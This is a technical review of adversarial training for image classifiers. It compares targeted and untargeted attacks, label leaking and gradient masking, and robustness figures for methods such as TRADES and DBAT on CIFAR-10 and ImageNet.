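| Target in one-step training | Random start | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under seven-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least likely class | No | 92.6% | 0.0% |
| Least likely class | Yes | 91.4% | 34.1% |
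| Most confusing class | No | 86.4% | 37.6% |
| Most confusing class | Yes | 89.9% | 46.8% |

A random start keeps the least-likely rule from failing completely, but the most-confusing rule does better with or without one. Wang and Zhang suggest that attacks targeting the least likely class are weak because a slight change seldom makes an image look like something very different.

Once training uses a random start and more than one step, further steps may add little. In an untargeted comparison, Wang and Zhang trained one network with seven small steps and another with two large ones. Under 100-step PGD, the first had 47.2% accuracy and the second 46.2%. Using too few steps is riskier with a larger budget. On ImageNet, with a budget of 16 levels, one-step training again led to severe gradient masking, and Wang and Zhang had to use two steps.

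Kurakin and colleagues also found that networks trained on one-step attacks at a single value of ε resisted only attacks at that value. They therefore drew a different ε for each image, between 0 and 16 levels.

### Attacked images only, or a mixture

Step 4 can replace the whole batch with attacked images, as Wang and Zhang do, or only part of it. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* gives a weight of one half each to the loss on a clean image and the loss on its attacked version. This weight was a first guess that worked well enough to keep.

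Kurakin and colleagues replaced 16 of the 32 images in each batch with attacked versions and gave each of those a weight of 0.3 in the loss, so attacked images carried about 23% of the total weight. They considered it important to mix clean and attacked images in each batch because their network used batch normalisation, which rescales the network's internal values by their average and spread over the batch.

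They also varied the number of attacked images. With none, accuracy was 78.2% on clean images and 27.8% under the one-step attack at 8 levels. Attacking only 4 of the 32 raised accuracy under attack to 69.4% without lowering clean accuracy. If the weight stayed at 0.3, those four images contributed about 4% of the loss. With 16 attacked images, accuracy was 77.6% on clean images and 76.1% under attack. With all 32, it was 76.3% and 75.9%, so attacking all the images rather than half lowered clean accuracy without improving accuracy under attack. This may not apply to many-step training, because a one-step attack is easy to resist and a few examples may be enough to teach a network to do so.

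### The targeted form of TRADES

TRADES, a widely used variant of adversarial training, keeps every clean image in the loss and adds a penalty when the network's prediction changes under attack:

L(x, y) + β · KL(p(x) ‖ p(x′))

Here p(x) is the vector of predicted probabilities. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ_i p_i(x) log(p_i(x)/p_i(x′)), which is zero when the two predictions agree. The constant β sets the price of disagreement. In the original method, the inner step looks for the x′ that maximises the divergence. Medi, Jung and Keuper (2025), in *TRIX*, replace it with a targeted attack:

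x′ = x + δ, where δ minimises L(x + δ, t) over the permitted perturbations

The outer loss keeps its form, with β set to 6. In the inner step, the untargeted attack needs a random start because the divergence is at its minimum at the clean image, so its gradient there is zero. The targeted attack can start at the clean image because the loss on the target normally has a nonzero gradient there.

The true label enters this objective only through the clean image. For the attacked image, the clean prediction takes its place, and the gradient of the penalty on the attacked logits is β(p(x′) − p(x)). In the three-class example, leaving out the factor β, this gives

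- after the attack on C: (−0.03, −0.02, 0.04)
- after the attack on B: (−0.12, 0.12, 0.00)

In ordinary adversarial training, the image attacked towards C pushed B's logit down by 0.37. In targeted TRADES, the same image pushes it slightly up, because the penalty responds only to what the attack changed, and this attack lowered B's probability a little. The clean term still pushes B down, but only at the original input. This suggests that the choice of target matters more in targeted TRADES than in ordinary targeted training, though the calculation covers one input and the experiments in *TRIX* do not isolate the effect.

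Anyone reproducing the method also has to choose the direction of the divergence. *TRIX* gives a general formula that compares the clean prediction with the attacked one, as above, but the loss for its own method swaps the two for targeted examples. The order matters because the divergence is not symmetric. For the attack on C, it is 0.015 in one direction and 0.018 in the other. This difference is small, but it would grow if the attack changed the prediction more.

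### Cost in gradient passes

Most of the extra computation in adversarial training comes from the attack. If one gradient pass is one forward and one backward run of the network on one image, an ordinary update needs one pass per image, and an attack with n steps adds n more.

| Training method | Passes per image | n = 1 | n = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Half of the batch attacked | 1 + n/2 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
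| Whole batch attacked, one target each | 1 + n | 2 | 8 |
| Targeted TRADES | 2 + n | 3 | 9 |
| Whole batch attacked towards all nine wrong classes | 1 + 9n | 10 | 64 |

An attack on one target takes as much compute as an untargeted attack. Setting the target to a constant class, looking it up in a table or drawing it at random adds no compute. Choosing the least likely or most confusing class requires the network's prediction on the clean image. An attack that starts from the clean image already computes this prediction in its first step, but one that starts from a random point needs an extra forward pass.

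On ImageNet, these multiples determine who has enough hardware for the training. Wang and Zhang trained a network with two-step attacks in about two days on 8 GPUs. They cite two earlier projects that used many-step attacks, one on 53 GPUs and the other on 128, with 30 steps per attack in the 128-GPU project. By the count above, a 30-step attack takes 31 passes per image and a two-step attack takes 3. The GPU numbers are only a rough guide because the machines differed so much.

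Developers can also save a little computation by starting the attacks late. Kurakin and colleagues used only clean images for the first 10,000 of about 150,000 updates and found no significant loss of accuracy. Delays of up to 40,000 updates reduced accuracy under large perturbations by as much as 4 points.

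## Why did early adversarial training on ImageNet use targeted attacks?

In 2016, Kurakin and colleagues set out to train a network adversarially on ImageNet, when earlier work on defences had used only small datasets such as MNIST and CIFAR-10. They chose a targeted attack mainly because the standard one-step untargeted attack revealed the correct label during training. Another reason became more prominent over the next two years. ImageNet has so many similar classes that an untargeted attack can succeed by causing a trivial mistake.

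### The least likely class, 2016

Kurakin and colleagues trained Inception v3 on the mixed batches described above, attacking half of each batch with one step towards the least likely class. They had also tried FGSM, the untargeted one-step attack, but the result was not a sensible measure of robustness. The table gives accuracy when they trained and tested with the same attack, with budgets in brightness levels.

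| Attack | Clean images | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 76.6% | 86.2% | 87.6% | 88.7% | 87.0% |
| One step towards the least likely class | 77.3% | 72.8% | 73.1% | 73.4% | 72.0% |

The network trained on FGSM classified attacked images about 10 to 12 percentage points more accurately than clean ones. Kurakin and colleagues called this label leaking. They believe it happens because FGSM uses the true label to compute the perturbation, and a single step turns that label into a simple, predictable pattern that the network can learn to recognise.

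In a linear classifier with weights w_i for class i, the gradient of the loss on the true label y with respect to the input is Σ_i p_i w_i − w_y, where p_i is the predicted probability of class i. The perturbation for a cat image therefore contains the cat weights, negated and scaled down. A targeted attack replaces w_y with w_t, the weights for the target class. If the target is random, the perturbation contains almost no information about the true class.

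*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* counts a label as leaked if the network classifies an image correctly when the attack used the true label but misclassifies it when the attack did not. The effect disappeared with attacks that ignore the true label, and also with attacks that take many steps, presumably because their perturbations are more varied. The paper also reports that the adversarially trained MNIST network from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* had leaked 79 labels out of 10,000. Nobody had noticed because the attack caused far more errors than the leak prevented.

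One way to avoid the leak is to keep FGSM but replace the true label with the network's own prediction. Training this way hardly helped. Under FGSM at 8 levels, the network had 40.9% accuracy, compared with 37.9% without adversarial training. Training on one step towards a random class gave 76.5%, and towards the least likely class 76.2%. The choice between these two targets therefore mattered much less than using a target at all.

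These figures all come from one-step attacks. In Kurakin and colleagues' ten-step experiments, the targeted attack was also the harder test. Ten steps towards the least likely class reduced the trained network's accuracy to 3.0%. With ten untargeted steps, its accuracy was 23.5%, compared with 26.4% for an undefended network, so training had made the network slightly less accurate under this attack. An ideal untargeted attack would cause at least as many errors as the targeted one, so this untargeted attack must have failed to find errors that existed for at least a fifth of the images.

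### Does leaking require the true label?

Na, Ko and Mukhopadhyay (2017), in *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding*, reported label leaking in networks that had never trained on attacks computed from the true label. They trained a 110-layer network on CIFAR-10 with one-step attacks towards the least likely class. It correctly classified 92.3% of clean images, 86.0% of images attacked with FGSM at 2 levels, and 95.2% of those attacked at 16 levels. An ideal attack cannot become weaker when larger perturbations are allowed, because it can still use the smaller ones.

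They explain this by the shape of the loss. On smaller networks, they compared the gradient at each clean image with that at its attacked version. For FGSM perturbations of about 1 to 3 levels, the two gradients were slightly negatively correlated. The loss can then rise and later fall along the direction of the attack, so that a longer step does less damage. They also found that the gradients for FGSM and least-likely images remained similar, which would explain why training on one attack changes how the network responds to the other. They conclude that leaking can happen in any network trained on one-step examples.

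Wang and Zhang later saw the same thing on CIFAR-10. Their network trained on one-step least-likely attacks, without a random start, had 92.6% accuracy on clean images and 97.9% under FGSM.

The disagreement is narrower than it seems, because in both experiments the FGSM attack used for testing still received the true label. The results show that leaking can happen without the true label in training, but not that it can happen when the attack used for testing doesn't receive it either. The least likely class may also give the network a clue about the true label. If a network almost always ranks "truck" last for cats, a perturbation towards "truck" suggests a cat. This clue would probably be stronger with ten classes than with 1,000, though none of these experiments tested that.

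The two explanations are compatible, since a network that had learned to recognise the perturbation could well have a loss that falls further out. One result fits the original account particularly well. When Wang and Zhang trained a network only on FGSM images without a random start, it had 99.1% accuracy under FGSM but 55.2% on clean images, as if it depended on the perturbation to identify the class.

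### Gradient masking, 2017

Using a target did not prevent a more serious problem. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) found that the 2016 ImageNet network had learned to make the one-step attack fail without becoming much harder to fool.

One-step training lowers L(θ, x′, y), where x′ is whatever the one-step attack produces. Because x′ depends on the weights, this loss can be low for two very different reasons. The network may be robust, with no damaging perturbation in the whole budget. Or its loss may curve so sharply near each image that the attack finds a harmless perturbation while much worse ones exist:

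L(θ, x′, y) ≪ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y)

The training loss doesn't show which of these happened, so Tramèr and colleagues compared the loss from the one-step attack with the loss from an iterative one on 1,000 images. The one-step attack reached 19% of the iterative attack's loss on an ordinary Inception v3, but 7% on the adversarially trained version. The trained network's gradients were larger on average, so the loss had not simply become flat.

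The error rates below are for attacks towards the least likely class with a budget of 16 levels. The random-start attack uses half the budget on random changes before computing its gradient.

| Attack | Ordinary Inception v3 | Adversarially trained Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|
| One step | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| One step, computed on a different network (Inception v4) | 43.8% | 36.3% |
| Random start, then one step | 80.0% | 64.8% |
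| Two gradient steps | 86.3% | 58.3% |

The adversarially trained network is more vulnerable to attacks computed on a different network than to attacks computed on itself, so another network's gradient is a better guide to its mistakes than its own gradient. The opposite is true for the ordinary network, as expected. Starting with a random step also works better against the trained network than starting with a gradient step, so the gradient at the original image is less useful than a random direction. Examples computed on the trained network were weak even against undefended networks, so the trained network had not just memorised how to resist one kind of perturbation.

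To fix this, Tramèr and colleagues used ensemble training, which takes some of the training examples from other networks with fixed weights. The network being trained cannot weaken these examples, and one-step examples transfer between networks well enough to be useful. The examples still targeted the least likely class. Tramèr and colleagues then attacked Inception v3 with examples transferred from networks that had not been used in its training. The strongest attack caused an error rate of 33.4%, compared with 40.8% after ordinary one-step training, while the error rate on clean images rose from 22.0% to 24.2%. Using several steps or a random start helped an attacker with access to the weights about as much as before. Ensemble training therefore helps mostly when the attacker doesn't have access to the weights.

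Researchers kept looking for ways to make one-step training work because it takes so little compute. As late as 2020, *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* described the existing methods as producing networks that only appear robust, and it proposed three penalties to correct this.

### What 1,000 classes change

Kurakin and colleagues avoided the true label because of label leaking. Many-step attacks avoid leaking too, but researchers continued to use targets with them because some ImageNet classes are very similar. An untargeted attack succeeds completely if it swaps one breed of sled dog for another, as in the earlier examples, although such a mistake would do little harm in most applications.

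Suppose ten of the 999 wrong classes closely resemble the true one. A uniformly random target is then one of those ten about 1% of the time, and the least likely class almost never is. Accuracy under a targeted attack therefore mainly measures whether the attacker can make the classifier label a dog as something unrelated. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) repeats a recommendation to treat this accuracy as the more meaningful measure on ImageNet, and uses targeted attacks for both training and testing.

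This is a reasonable choice if confusing two breeds is harmless. But the rule excludes easy mistakes whether or not they matter. Some classes look alike but have very different consequences, such as edible and poisonous mushrooms, and an attacker who would accept any error will look for an easy one. Training on random targets also rarely exposes the network to the mistakes that are easiest to cause.

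### Random targets and thirty steps, 2018

Kurakin and colleagues had gained nothing from training on many-step examples. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, succeeded with such training on ImageNet, using far more computation. They drew each target uniformly at random and ran PGD for 30 steps of one brightness level each, keeping every pixel within 16 levels of its original value. The attack started from the clean images in one batch out of five, and from random points within the allowed range in the rest. Unlike the 2016 method, theirs trained on attacked images only. Training a 152-layer ResNet took about 52 hours on 128 GPUs.

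They also tested with random targets, and counted any misclassification as an error. The ResNet-152 had 52.5% accuracy under 10 steps of PGD and 39.2% under 2,000. The best earlier result, from *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, was 27.9% under 10 steps, though on a different network. Accuracy had nearly levelled off between 1,000 and 2,000 steps, which is some evidence that the network did not resist short attacks merely because its gradients were hard to follow.

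The paper's title refers to four blocks that Xie and colleagues added to the network. The blocks average the network's internal features over all positions in the image to remove the noise that an attack creates in those features. They raised accuracy by about three points, to 55.7% under 10-step attacks and 42.6% under 2,000-step attacks, but most of the robustness came from the training.

This adversarial training lowered the accuracy of the ResNet-152 without the extra blocks on clean images from 78.9%, with ordinary training, to 62.3%, whereas one-step training in 2016 had lowered accuracy by less than one point.

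Wang and Zhang reported that the same ResNet-152 had an accuracy of 41.7% under 100 attack steps towards random targets, but only 17.1% under 10 untargeted steps and 7.3% under 100. The 100-step untargeted attack therefore fooled the network on most of the images it had classified correctly under the targeted one. Some of those mistakes are presumably between similar breeds, but accuracy alone doesn't show how many.

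### The most confusing class, 2018

Wang and Zhang wanted a one-step attack that avoided both label leaking and gradient masking, so that training would need much less hardware. They used a targeted attack but rejected the least likely class as the target because attacks towards it are too weak. They tested a CIFAR-10 network trained with untargeted one-step attacks from a random start. Its accuracy was 75.5% after a single step towards the least likely class and 55.4% after a single step towards the most confusing class, compared with 55.8% under FGSM.

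Their method, bilateral adversarial training, also alters the label. It takes some weight from the true class and divides it among the wrong classes in proportion to

v_k − v_min + γ, with v_k = −log p_k

where v_min is the value for the most confusing class and γ is a small constant, such as 0.01. The total moved is as large as possible while the true class keeps at least β times the weight of any other. In the cat example from the first section, v is 1.35 for dog and 3.35 for airplane. With β = 9, the new label is about 0.90 cat, 0.10 airplane and 0.0005 dog. Dog gets almost nothing because the altered image already leans towards dog, and training has to push that probability down. If all the wrong classes were equally likely, they would get equal shares, which is the common technique of label smoothing.

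The altered labels account for most of the improvement. Under 20 steps of untargeted PGD on CIFAR-10, one-step training towards the most confusing class gave 43.4% accuracy, and ordinary seven-step untargeted training gave 47.6%. Altering the labels raised these figures to 55.3% and 53.2% respectively. Wang and Zhang trained for longer with a budget of 4 levels and reached 63.7% under 100-step PGD with a test budget of 8 levels, compared with 47.2% for the seven-step method.

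Their own results already gave reasons for caution. When the attack maximised the margin instead of the cross-entropy, their network's accuracy fell to 60.7%, while the seven-step network's did not fall. They had also designed the method around the hypothesis that small gradients make a network robust, reasoning that gradient-based attacks are then likely to fail. But small gradients can stop an attack from finding adversarial examples that still exist. In 2020, Croce and Hein used AutoAttack to test a network trained with this method, and its accuracy was only about 29%.

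Wang and Zhang's two-step training on ImageNet also needed the altered labels, and went very badly without them. The table compares their ResNet-152 with Xie and colleagues' ResNet-152 without the denoising blocks.

| Training | Clean images | Untargeted, 10 steps | Untargeted, 100 steps | Random target, 10 steps | Random target, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps, most confusing class, altered labels | 63.9% | 19.8% | 7.4% | 46.5% | 26.6% |
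| Thirty steps, random target | 62.3% | 17.1% | 7.3% | 52.5% | 41.7% |

The two networks are equally weak against a 100-step untargeted attack, but the thirty-step network is 15 points better against random targets. Wang and Zhang attribute this advantage to training on that same attack and to using much more computation. They recommend testing with both kinds of attack. The following year, Gowal and colleagues still described training against random targets at 16/255 as the usual practice on ImageNet.

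## Does training on targeted attacks give as much robustness as training on untargeted ones?

On CIFAR-10, training on randomly targeted attacks produces a less robust network than training on untargeted attacks, and the size of the gap depends on the training method. The inequality above does not imply this result, because it compares attacks on a single trained network. A weaker attack could in principle produce a more robust network when used in training.

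The most direct comparison is in an appendix to *Splitting the Difference on Adversarial Training* (Levi and Kontorovich, 2023). Levi and Kontorovich took two standard methods, replaced the untargeted PGD in the training loop with PGD towards a random class, and tested the networks with AutoAttack.

| Training method | Attack in training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
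| Standard adversarial training | Untargeted | 85.10% | 51.52% |
| Standard adversarial training | Random target | about 88% | 45.94% |
| TRADES | Untargeted | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| TRADES | Random target | 85.99% | 52.32% |

Training on random targets instead of untargeted attacks lowered the robust accuracy of standard adversarial training by 5.58 points and raised its clean accuracy by almost 3 points. With TRADES, robust accuracy fell by 0.76 points and clean accuracy rose by 1.07. Levi and Kontorovich used a wide 34-layer ResNet, ten attack steps and the usual perturbation budget of 8/255, and averaged their results over five runs. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so an accuracy near 50% has a sampling error of about half a point. The 5.58-point loss is far too large to be due to chance, but the 0.76-point loss could be.

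### What the lost robustness buys

Adversarial training already costs clean accuracy. The same kind of network reached 95.43% with ordinary training, and *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) still describes such a loss as common. Random targets recover part of it. Whether that is worth the lost robustness depends on how many inputs an attacker alters. If the share is q, overall accuracy is

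(1 − q) · clean accuracy + q · robust accuracy

For standard adversarial training, random targets give the higher total when q is below about 35%. Ordinary training with no defence does even better below about 14%, so random targets are the best of the three options only when q is between about 14% and 35%. For TRADES, random targets give the higher total up to about 58%.

Even in that range there are better options. Levi and Kontorovich's main results include Generalist, which combines the weights of two separately trained networks. It had 91.03% clean accuracy and 52.91% under AutoAttack, beating standard training on random targets on both. An average over inputs is also the wrong measure if the attacker needs only one success.

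### A second label for attacked images

Levi and Kontorovich ran this comparison to check whether random targets help other methods as much as they help double boundary adversarial training (DBAT), the researchers' own method. DBAT changes the label in step 4 of the training loop. With K classes, the network has 2K outputs. A clean image keeps its label y, and its attacked version gets the label y + K, so on CIFAR-10 the network learns "cat" and "attacked cat" as separate classes. At test time, the network picks the label with the largest of the 20 probabilities, and either of the two cat labels counts as "cat".

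The idea is that attacked cats look different enough to the network that one boundary around all cats is more complicated than two separate ones. Levi and Kontorovich support it with a bound from learning theory, in which the gap between training and test error grows with

√((V + log(k/δ)) / n)

Here V measures how complex each class's boundary can be, k is the number of classes, n is the number of training examples, and δ is the allowed probability that the bound fails. Splitting the classes might halve V. It also doubles k, but this has little effect because k appears inside a logarithm. They present this only as a plausibility argument. Among other simplifications, it assumes that the attacker fixes the perturbation function before seeing any data, whereas DBAT recomputes its perturbations as the network changes.

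Levi and Kontorovich give two reasons for using random targets. First, the network learns "attacked cat" from examples, and random targets make those examples more varied, while untargeted attacks might concentrate them in a small region. Second, an untargeted attack can be wasted on moving a cat image towards "attacked cat", which counts as a correct answer. DBAT avoids this by drawing the target from the 18 labels that do not belong to the true class. An untargeted attack restricted to the original ten labels would avoid it too.

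| Attack in DBAT training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | 92.18% | 44.13% |
| Random target | 95.01% | 40.08% |
| Least likely class | 95.67% | 34.42% |

Random targets therefore help DBAT keep its clean accuracy, but they do not make it more robust than untargeted attacks do. Targeting the least likely class makes it less robust than random targets do.

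The trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness also depends on how much weight the loss gives to attacked images. The figures above are for equal weight on clean and attacked images. When Levi and Kontorovich gave attacked images eight times the weight of clean ones, still with random targets, the network had 92.56% clean accuracy and 45.91% accuracy under AutoAttack. Both figures are higher than those for untargeted attacks at equal weight. Untargeted training might also improve with a different weight, so the table doesn't show which attack gives the better trade-off once the developer has tuned everything else.

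### Attacker access, and why PGD gives higher figures

These DBAT figures are for an attacker who has the weights and knows exactly how the defender reduces 20 outputs to ten. Levi and Kontorovich consider this attacker the least realistic, because the reduction rule is not part of the trained network and a defender could keep it secret or change it. For the network trained on random targets, accuracy under AutoAttack is 47.82% if the attacker has to guess the rule and 50.31% if the attacker ignores it.

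The 40.08% should still be compared with the 51.52% for standard adversarial training, because the attacker knows the whole defence in both cases. An attacker who didn't know how the defender combines each pair of outputs would have few natural rules to guess from, and none of those tested helps by itself. Against the fully informed attacker, accuracy was 39.81% when the defender took the sum of each pair instead of the maximum, and 39.93% when the defender took the mean.

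Under 200 steps of ordinary PGD, DBAT looks as robust as standard adversarial training, with 54.61% accuracy compared with 54.45%. AutoAttack lowers DBAT's accuracy by a further 14.5 points, but standard training's by only 2.9. Levi and Kontorovich think this is because DBAT learns its attacked classes from PGD examples and so handles PGD best. That may be part of the reason, but DBAT doesn't always do worse against unfamiliar attacks. A Carlini–Wagner attack with the same budget left it with 55.38% accuracy after 100 steps, slightly more than the 54.91% left by PGD. AutoAttack's targeted searches may be finding errors that a single untargeted search misses, though the published results include only AutoAttack's combined figure.

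Other training methods show such gaps too. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), a network trained with one-step attacks had 51.31% accuracy under 50-step PGD and 42.43% under AutoAttack. *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) reports that networks with higher clean accuracy did better under PGD but slightly worse under a Carlini–Wagner attack. It attributes this to PGD pushing an image away from the true class in general, while the Carlini–Wagner attack finds the easiest wrong class to reach. If so, a developer who tests only with PGD could believe that higher clean accuracy doesn't reduce robustness.

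Extra labels make robustness even harder to measure. *Target Training Does Adversarial Training Without Adversarial Samples* gave a second label to copies of the clean images. Its CIFAR-10 network, trained without any attacked images, kept 84.8% accuracy under a Carlini–Wagner attack that looks for the smallest change. According to the paper, the attack ends at the second label because almost no change is needed to reach it. The accuracy therefore shows that the attack was diverted, but not that harmful perturbations are absent.

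Much as Levi and Kontorovich do, *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training* (2024) argues that requiring a classifier to assign clean and attacked images the same class is too strict, and it adds dummy classes to relax the requirement. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026) responds with an attack designed to break such defences. An attack designed around the paired labels in DBAT might likewise push DBAT's accuracy below 40.08%.

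### Random targets seldom hit the similar classes

The most likely reason for the 5.58-point loss is that untargeted attacks concentrate on the mistakes that are easiest to cause. Croce and Hein's gradient formula, given in the first section, suggests this because an untargeted step favours the most probable wrong classes.

In *Improving Adversarial Robustness with Self-Paced Hard-Class Pair Reweighting*, Hou, Han and Li (2023) reach the same conclusion and describe untargeted attacks as targeted in practice. Their proof assumes that the classifier gives the true class a probability of 1, which would make the gradient zero. Croce and Hein's exact formula does not need this assumption. Hou, Han and Li also measured the effect on an undefended CIFAR-10 network. After 20 steps of untargeted PGD, the network classified more than 40% of dog images as cats and more than 40% of cat images as dogs.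 If the errors had been spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, each class would have received at most about 11% of the images.

A random rule picks "cat" as the target for a dog the same 11% of the time. Levi and Kontorovich trained for 200 passes through the data, so a random rule would aim at "cat" about 22 times for each dog image. An untargeted attack would make the network label the image "cat" about 80 times at the rate for the undefended network, or about 60 times at the 30.6% that Hou and colleagues measured after their own robust training. These figures are rough because the rate changes during training. They suggest that random targets train the network on the important mistakes, but much less often than untargeted attacks do.

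The DBAT results fit this account. The least likely rule almost never picks a similar class, the random rule sometimes does, and the untargeted attack favours such classes. Their robust accuracies follow the same order. Robey and colleagues go further by attacking every wrong class during training and keeping the most damaging result.

If similar classes matter this much, giving them more weight in training should help. Hou and colleagues test this with self-paced adversarial training (SPAT), which keeps the attack untargeted and changes the loss. Before computing the loss on clean images, it multiplies each logit by a factor:

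- true class y: 1 − cos θ_y + β
- wrong class j: cos θ_j + β

Here θ_j is the angle between the network's internal representation of the image and its weights for class j, and β is a constant set to 0.2. Suppose a cat image has cosines of 0.6 for cat, 0.5 for dog and −0.1 for airplane, and each logit is five times its cosine, as in the default setting. Ordinary cross-entropy pushes the dog logit down about 20 times as hard as the airplane logit. With the factors, which are 0.7 for dog and 0.1 for airplane, the ratio is about 42 if training treats the factors as constants.

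SPAT also adds a penalty to the TRADES divergence:

Σ_j [ p_j(x) · log(p_j(x) / p_j(x′)) ]²

Squaring makes large changes in a class's probability count for more, and the factor p_j(x) gives most weight to the classes to which the network already assigns high probability.

On a ResNet-18, SPAT had 58.33% accuracy under 20-step PGD, compared with 51.82% for TRADES. Under AutoAttack the two were much closer, at 48.09% and 47.32%. Most of the PGD gain came from other parts of the method. Removing the logit factors lowered accuracy under PGD from 59.56% to 58.74%, while removing the new penalty lowered it to 56.14%. Hou and colleagues give good evidence that untargeted attacks concentrate on similar classes, but these results are only weak evidence that extra emphasis on those classes makes a network more robust. They did not train on random targets, so their experiments don't directly test whether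 this concentration causes the gap that Levi and Kontorovich found.

### Why TRADES lost less

If missing the similar classes fully explained the loss of robustness, TRADES should have lost robustness too. The three-class calculation in the section on training even suggested that the choice of target would matter more under TRADES, but the evidence here goes against that. Levi and Kontorovich don't test an explanation, so the following are conjectures.

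For a clean cat image, dog is usually the most probable mistake, so the clean term in TRADES pushes the dog logit down at every update, whichever class the attack targets. The penalty term then penalizes changes in the prediction on nearby images. A network that learns not to shift its prediction towards airplane may also shift it less towards dog. Standard adversarial training has no clean term, so it depends more on the attack to find the most probable mistakes.

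The untargeted attack in TRADES also maximises the divergence instead of the loss on the true label, so it may cause fewer errors than the attack in standard adversarial training. Replacing it with a targeted attack would then reduce robustness less.

The small loss could also come from how the networks were compared. The untargeted TRADES network has a listed accuracy of 55.56% under 200 steps of PGD and 56.43% under 1,000. More steps should not make the attack weaker, so the figures may come from different networks or settings. Levi and Kontorovich trained DBAT with two aids, averaging the weights over training and blanking out a small square of each image. Together they added 2.21 points of clean accuracy and 3.55 points of robust accuracy. If the random-target networks had these aids and the untargeted ones did not, the true loss from using random targets would be several points larger,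 for both standard training and TRADES.

### Equal budgets, unequal attacks

An attack aimed at a random target is usually weaker than an untargeted one with the same budget and number of steps. Training on it may therefore act much like untargeted training with a smaller budget, which should also raise clean accuracy and lower robustness. Levi and Kontorovich kept the budget at 8/255 rather than adjusting it so that both attacks did equal damage. Their result shows what happens when a developer swaps one attack for the other, but it can't separate the effects of the attack's direction and strength.

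They also varied the target only on CIFAR-10, whose images are 32 by 32 pixels. The loss of robustness might be larger on data with more classes, where a random target is less likely to be any particular similar class. Medi and colleagues also compare targeted with untargeted training, but mainly to see how accuracy differs between classes.

On ImageNet, *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale* (2019) used random targets for both training and testing, so it did not measure untargeted robustness. Gowal and colleagues ran untargeted attacks on three ImageNet networks trained on random targets. All three kept some robustness, but the researchers had no network trained on untargeted attacks to compare them with. Wang and Zhang's ImageNet comparison changed the labels and the number of attack steps along with the target, so it cannot isolate the target's effect either.

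## Is an opponent that tries every target stronger than an untargeted one?

An attack that tries every wrong class and keeps the best result usually finds more errors than an untargeted attack. On adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, the difference is typically two or three points of robust accuracy, and on a few networks it is more than ten. Ideal attacks would not differ because, as proved above, an ideal untargeted attack causes an error wherever the best target would. Real attacks differ because many maximise a quantity that tracks errors poorly, and because their searches can get stuck even when they maximise the right quantity.

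### High loss without an error

Most untargeted attacks maximise the cross-entropy loss on the true label, −log p_y, which depends only on the true class's probability. But whether the network misclassifies the image also depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the wrong classes. Suppose one permitted perturbation of a CIFAR-10 image leaves the true class at 0.11 and the nine wrong classes at about 0.099 each, so the prediction is still correct even though the loss is 2.2. Another perturbation gives the true class 0.49 and a single wrong class 0.51, which makes the network wrong with a loss of only 0.71. An attack that maximised the loss perfectly would choose the first perturbation and miss the error.

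With K classes, a correct prediction requires p_y to be at least 1/K, so a loss above log K guarantees an error. An error requires p_y to be at most 1/2, so a loss below log 2 guarantees a correct prediction. Between these values, the prediction can be right or wrong. The two thresholds are equal with two classes, but the range between them is 0.69 to 2.30 with ten classes and 0.69 to 6.91 with 1,000.

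Robey and colleagues also give a case where exact maximisation fails on a linear classifier. The input has two coordinates, the logits are

z_1 = −x2, z_2 = −x1, z_3 = x1

and the true class is 1. The input is (0, −1), and the attacker may move it by a Euclidean distance of up to 0.8.

| Attack | Change to the input | Logits | Loss | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | 1, 0, 0 | 0.55 | Correct |
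| Maximum cross-entropy | (0, 0.8) | 0.2, 0, 0 | 0.97 | Correct |
| Maximum margin of class 3 | (0.57, 0.57) | 0.43, −0.57, 0.57 | 0.92 | Class 3 (error) |

Reaching classes 2 and 3 requires moving x1 in opposite directions. The cross-entropy attack leaves x1 unchanged and uses its whole budget to lower the true class's logit, which helps both wrong classes but not enough for either to overtake it. A targeted attack succeeds by moving x1 in the direction that favors its target. However, this example supports attacking the margin more than it supports trying every target. An untargeted attack on the largest margin would also succeed from almost any starting point, because any small movement in x1 puts one wrong class ahead of the other.

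The cross-entropy gradient can also round to zero. Yu and Xu (2023), in *Efficient Loss Function by Minimizing the Detrimental Effect of Floating-point Errors*, calculated that in single precision this happens once the largest logit leads the second by about 103. One CIFAR-10 defence had leads in the thousands, but a network trained with TRADES had none above 10. Smaller rounding errors remain when the lead is small, and they grow as an image nears the point where the prediction changes. Yu and Xu reduce these errors by rescaling the logits at each step, but they do not expect this to correct every overestimate of robustness.

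### Why the margin is not always enough

An attack on the largest margin has the right objective, but it can still climb towards a class that cannot overtake the true one. Gowal and colleagues show this with a linear classifier that has three classes and takes one number as input, which the attacker can shift by up to ε in either direction. Moving right brings one wrong class closer to the true class, but not enough to overtake it within the budget. Moving left far enough makes the other wrong class overtake it. An untargeted attack that starts in the right half moves to the right edge and fails. It therefore succeeds half the time from one random start and 75% of the time from two. Two targeted runs, one for each wrong class, always succeed. In a second example, where the slope leads away from the error over more of the range, two random starts succeed only 25% of the time.

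They then drew a million random linear classifiers with three classes. When an error existed, the untargeted attack with two random starts found it 96.16% of the time. It never failed when both wrong classes were within reach, but it succeeded 92.39% of the time when only one was. With more classes, the untargeted attack also missed more errors when fewer classes were within reach. This is a flaw in a robustness test, because a good defence leaves few classes within reach.

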